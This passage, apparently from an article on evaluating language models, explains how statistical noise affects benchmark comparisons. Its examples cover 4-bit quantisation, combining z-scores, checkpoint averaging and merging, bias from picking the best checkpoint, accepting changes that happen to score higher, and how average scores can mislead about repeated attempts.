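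Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with versions stored at 4 bits per weight, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They assumed a disagreement rate of 10%, at which the comparison could reliably detect a difference of 4.0 points. All 16 differences were smaller than that. The largest was a loss of 3.2 points for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. At a disagreement rate of 5%, the limit would have been 2.8 points and this loss would have exceeded it. They could not check which rate was right because they had not kept the answers to individual questions.

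Kübler and colleagues found that their 4-bit versions of two other models disagreed with the originals on 12.6% and 10.6% of questions, which suggests that 10% was a reasonable guess. At 10% disagreement, a true loss of one point on 500 questions would reach significance only about one time in nine. A report that 4-bit storage causes "no significant loss" on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence against a loss of a point or two.

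The prompt's wording can change the score more than the compression does. On MMLU, Zhuang and colleagues tried three templates on 50 questions each, and the scores varied by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model. Part of that range is noise, because with 50 questions a single answer changes the score by two points. Still, a comparison is hard to interpret if the two versions get different templates, and using the same template for both takes no extra work. The paper also recommends publishing b and c so that readers can run the paired test themselves.

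### Small gains on several benchmarks

A gain too small to establish on one benchmark may become convincing if it appears on several. Averaging the raw scores is a poor way to check this, because noise from a small benchmark can dominate the average. For two models near 50%, the paired standard error is about 0.4 points on MMLU and 3.9 on HumanEval. The average of the two score gaps has a standard error of 2.0 points, about five times that of MMLU alone.

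Wang suggests combining z-scores instead:

z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √( Σ wᵢ² ),

where wᵢ is the weight of benchmark i. Equal weights are the recommended starting point, and a developer can give more weight to benchmarks that matter more. Four benchmarks with z-scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 give 4.6/2, or 2.3, although none of the four is significant alone.

The formula assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent. This is plausible when comparing two fixed checkpoints, because the questions and answers differ between benchmarks. The assumption fails when comparing training recipes, because a single lucky run can raise the scores on all four benchmarks at once. In that case, combining z-scores cannot replace repeating the training.

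### Averaging scores and merging weights

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports a 2.93-point gain on the grammar test BLiMP that became a loss of 0.28 points when averaged over six checkpoints. The model was ahead at only two of the six. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.8 if they are independent. The loss is smaller than that standard error, so it is no better established than the gain was.

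The paper calls a gain stable if its average across checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation. With six independent checkpoints, chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Only one of the 12 BLiMP comparisons met this standard, but 10 of the 12 did when the researchers averaged ten other benchmarks. On the ten-benchmark average, every comparison had the same direction at the last checkpoint as it did when averaged over all six. The rule is a sensible filter for checkpoint noise, but it ignores data noise and seed noise, and nearly all the comparisons rest on one run of each kind.

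Averaging also slightly improved decisions when Heineman and colleagues compared 25 training datasets. The table shows how often models with 60 million and one billion parameters put pairs of datasets in the same order. The scores are based on the probability of the correct answer and averaged over 30 tasks.

| Scores averaged over the last checkpoints | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Neither size | 68.9% |
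| Large models only | 69.5% |
| Small models only | 70.7% |
| Both | 71.3% |

The 2.4-point improvement is about seven of the 300 possible pairs. Averaging helped much more when the score was accuracy, probably because probability-based scores already fluctuate less. Results on five of the single benchmarks in the paper's main comparison got worse, by at most 0.9 points.

Averaging also helped with stopping weak runs early. Heineman and colleagues compared how models ranked partway through training with their final ranking. At almost every step, a moving average of the scores predicted the final ranking better than the score from a single checkpoint did. A moving average is therefore useful for choosing between runs, although the variation that remains after averaging is a poor basis for an error bar.

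Merging checkpoints is a different operation that averages their weights to produce a new model, which the developer then tests. Wang and colleagues do this in MaP, using the merged model only for evaluation while training continues from the original weights. To measure how steadily scores improved, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and near 0 if the order is random. Merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75. The exception was MMLU, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

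The average of five scores describes a typical checkpoint from that stretch of training. The merged model may score higher or lower than all five, because a model's score is not a simple function of its weights. MaP's theory compares merging to lowering the learning rate, which often improves a model. If one run's score comes from a merged model and the other's from a single checkpoint, the gap may be due to the merging rather than the recipe.

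Merging checkpoints also leaves in place sampling noise that averaging their scores would reduce. A merged model that answers each question once has as much sampling noise as any other model. On a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where much of the noise comes from sampling, the average score of five checkpoints should therefore be steadier than a single score from the merged model.

A smooth merged curve can also be misleading. If a developer merges the last four checkpoints at every step, neighbouring merged models share three of their four checkpoints. Their scores will then move together even if the merged model is not a reliable guide to the run, and the differences between successive scores will underestimate the noise between separate runs.

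### Choosing the best checkpoint

Averaging reduces noise because high and low scores cancel. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score biases the result upward, because it favours checkpoints whose scores were raised by noise. If several checkpoints are equally good and their noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of five scores is on average 1.2σ too high, the best of ten 1.5σ and the best of 20 1.9σ. With a curve noise of 1.1 points, comparing B's best checkpoint out of ten with A's last one gives B an average advantage of 1.7 points even if B is no better than A.

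Verma's evaluation, which used about 36 questions per dataset, had this problem. The model was a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower.

Noise alone could explain drops of this size. Under Wang's rule for sampled answers, prediction noise on 36 questions is about 6 points at a score of 50%, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 9 points better than it is. The choice of questions adds further error, which has little effect on the choice between checkpoints of one run but does affect the choice of which dataset to advertise.

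Verma now considers 36 questions enough only for a rough check and selects checkpoints on 500. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 50% extends 4.4 points either way, which Verma takes as enough to detect a five-point gap between two checkpoints. That interval applies to a single score, and two independent scores would need to differ by 6.2 points. But when both checkpoints answer the same questions, the error of the gap is usually about the same as the error of a single score, so 4.4 points is roughly the right threshold. Even then, the comparison would miss a true five-point gap about 40% of the time.

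Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of Verma's best model gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a difference of nearly eight points. Verma suspects differences in the data files, the search system, the software that extracts answers or the checkpoint, and leaves the true average unresolved. The model was the best of its family in both evaluations. Statistical tests assume that both scores come from the same procedure, so a developer should check that before calculating a standard error.

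The safest approach is to select a checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. If no second set is available, scoring fresh answers to the same questions removes the luck from sampling answers but not from the choice of questions.

### Keeping every change that scores higher

The same bias builds up when people or AI agents make many small changes to a training program and keep each one that improves the score. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) is a study of public contests that work this way. They point out that if the old and new versions are each run once and any improvement counts, a change that does nothing has an even chance of passing. In a test with their own training runs, renaming a variable passed 8 times out of 20.

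Each useless change that passes also adds a false gain to the record. If a single run has a noise of one point, the difference between two runs has a noise of 1.4 points, and the useless changes that pass show an average gain of 1.1 points. If a developer tries ten useless changes, remeasuring both versions each time, about five will pass. The recorded gains will add up to more than five points, although the program is no better than before.

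A stricter threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a useless change passes only 2.5% of the time, but at least one of 20 such changes will pass about 40% of the time. Zanolini and Le's remedy for contests includes measuring accepted changes again on fresh runs and paying only for the gain found there. A laboratory can make the same check by rerunning the original program and the final one several times each. If the recorded gains were mostly luck, the total gain in the fresh runs will be much smaller.

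### Significant differences that mislead

With enough answers per question, averaging will make almost any consistent difference statistically significant, so Wang recommends a separate standard for how large a gain has to be to matter. One possible standard is the gain from making the model larger. If a new recipe adds 0.2 points and a slightly bigger model would add 2 points, the recipe may not be worth its complexity, however small its p-value.

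A model with a higher average score can also be less useful in practice. Wang imagines a model A that has a 10% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, and a model B that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A only 10%, a gap that would be statistically significant on any test. But if users can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs, and can let the model try many times, B stays at 50% while A's chance of solving a given problem at least once keeps rising.

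| Attempts per problem | Problems A solves | Problems B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 22 | 90% | 50% |
| 44 | 99% | 50% |

Wang warns that post-training, the stage that adapts a model after its initial training, can cause this kind of loss by making the answers less varied. The average score would rise while the model becomes able to solve fewer of the problems at all. A developer who expects users to try repeatedly should also track the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

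A higher average also barely helps users who sample many answers and take the most common one, if that answer was already right. For example, training might raise the chance of success on every question from 60% to 90% while the vote's accuracy stays near 100%. Wang still recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, such as changing the architecture or optimiser, where the developer isn't tuning for a particular test and has no reason to expect the change to make answers more or less varied.
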